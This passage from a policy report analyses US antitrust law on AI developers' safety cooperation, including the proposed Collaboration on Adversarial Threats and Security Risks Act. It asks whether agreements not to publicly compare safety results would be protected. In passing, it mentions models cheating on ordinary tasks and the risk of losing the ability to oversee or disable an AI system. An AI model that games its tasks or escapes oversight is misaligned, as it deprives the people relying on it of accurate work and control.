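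The Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Singh thinks existing safety cooperation may be unlawful. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave more than 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair security flaws. Singh warns that sharing technical information and best practices within this group could align the members' behaviour and leave excluded companies less secure. Singh suggests that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department gives its view of a proposed collaboration. The department issued several of these letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter does not prevent the department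 from suing later, but it makes a lawsuit much less likely.

Others, including Miller in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argue that developers' existing options leave more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat agreements to slow AI releases. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One cited *Professional Engineers* as a possible obstacle to weighing safety against competition at all. Another pointed out that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

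### Would new protection cover an agreement not to compare?

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the most developed proposal, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, on 23 July 2026, with sponsors from both parties in the House. It does not appear to have become law. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage.

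According to Just Security, the act would cover six kinds of risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons, distillation by companies in hostile countries, and losing the ability to oversee or disable an AI system. It would protect developers that address those risks by exchanging information, assisting each other, or coordinating a delay in developing or releasing a model. The two people who wrote the article helped shape the bill through the Law Reform Institute, so their confidence in its safeguards deserves some caution.

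The safeguards are substantial. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. It would need internal controls on how it used the information it received and would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law.

An agreement not to compare safety results would probably fall outside this protection, because developers that promise to keep comparisons from the public are not exchanging information, assisting each other or delaying a model. An earlier version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, has the same problem. It would have protected companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" about a security risk. Many comparisons also cover subjects other than security risks, such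 as how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks.

Developers might make a restriction on comparison a condition of sharing information. For example, one could agree to reveal a serious weakness only if the others promised not to mention it in their advertising. A promise that lasted until the weakness was repaired would fit the act's purpose, but a permanent one would be hard to defend as serving only security, especially if it also covered results the other developers had obtained on their own.

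The other proposals have similar limits. Abbott would deny protection to restrictions unrelated to a collaboration's legitimate aims, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute endorses this. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already excludes most agreements on how a venture's members market their products. Felstead's proposed exception concerns limits on output, so it would not obviously change this.

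A law that protected sharing could still strengthen tacit coordination, because developers could legally exchange safety results in private while each separately chose not to publish comparisons. The act's internal controls might not prevent this, since it would be hard to prove that a developer had used what it learned about its rivals when deciding how much to spend on safety. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring developers that use the protection to publish comparable results once any urgent danger has passed.
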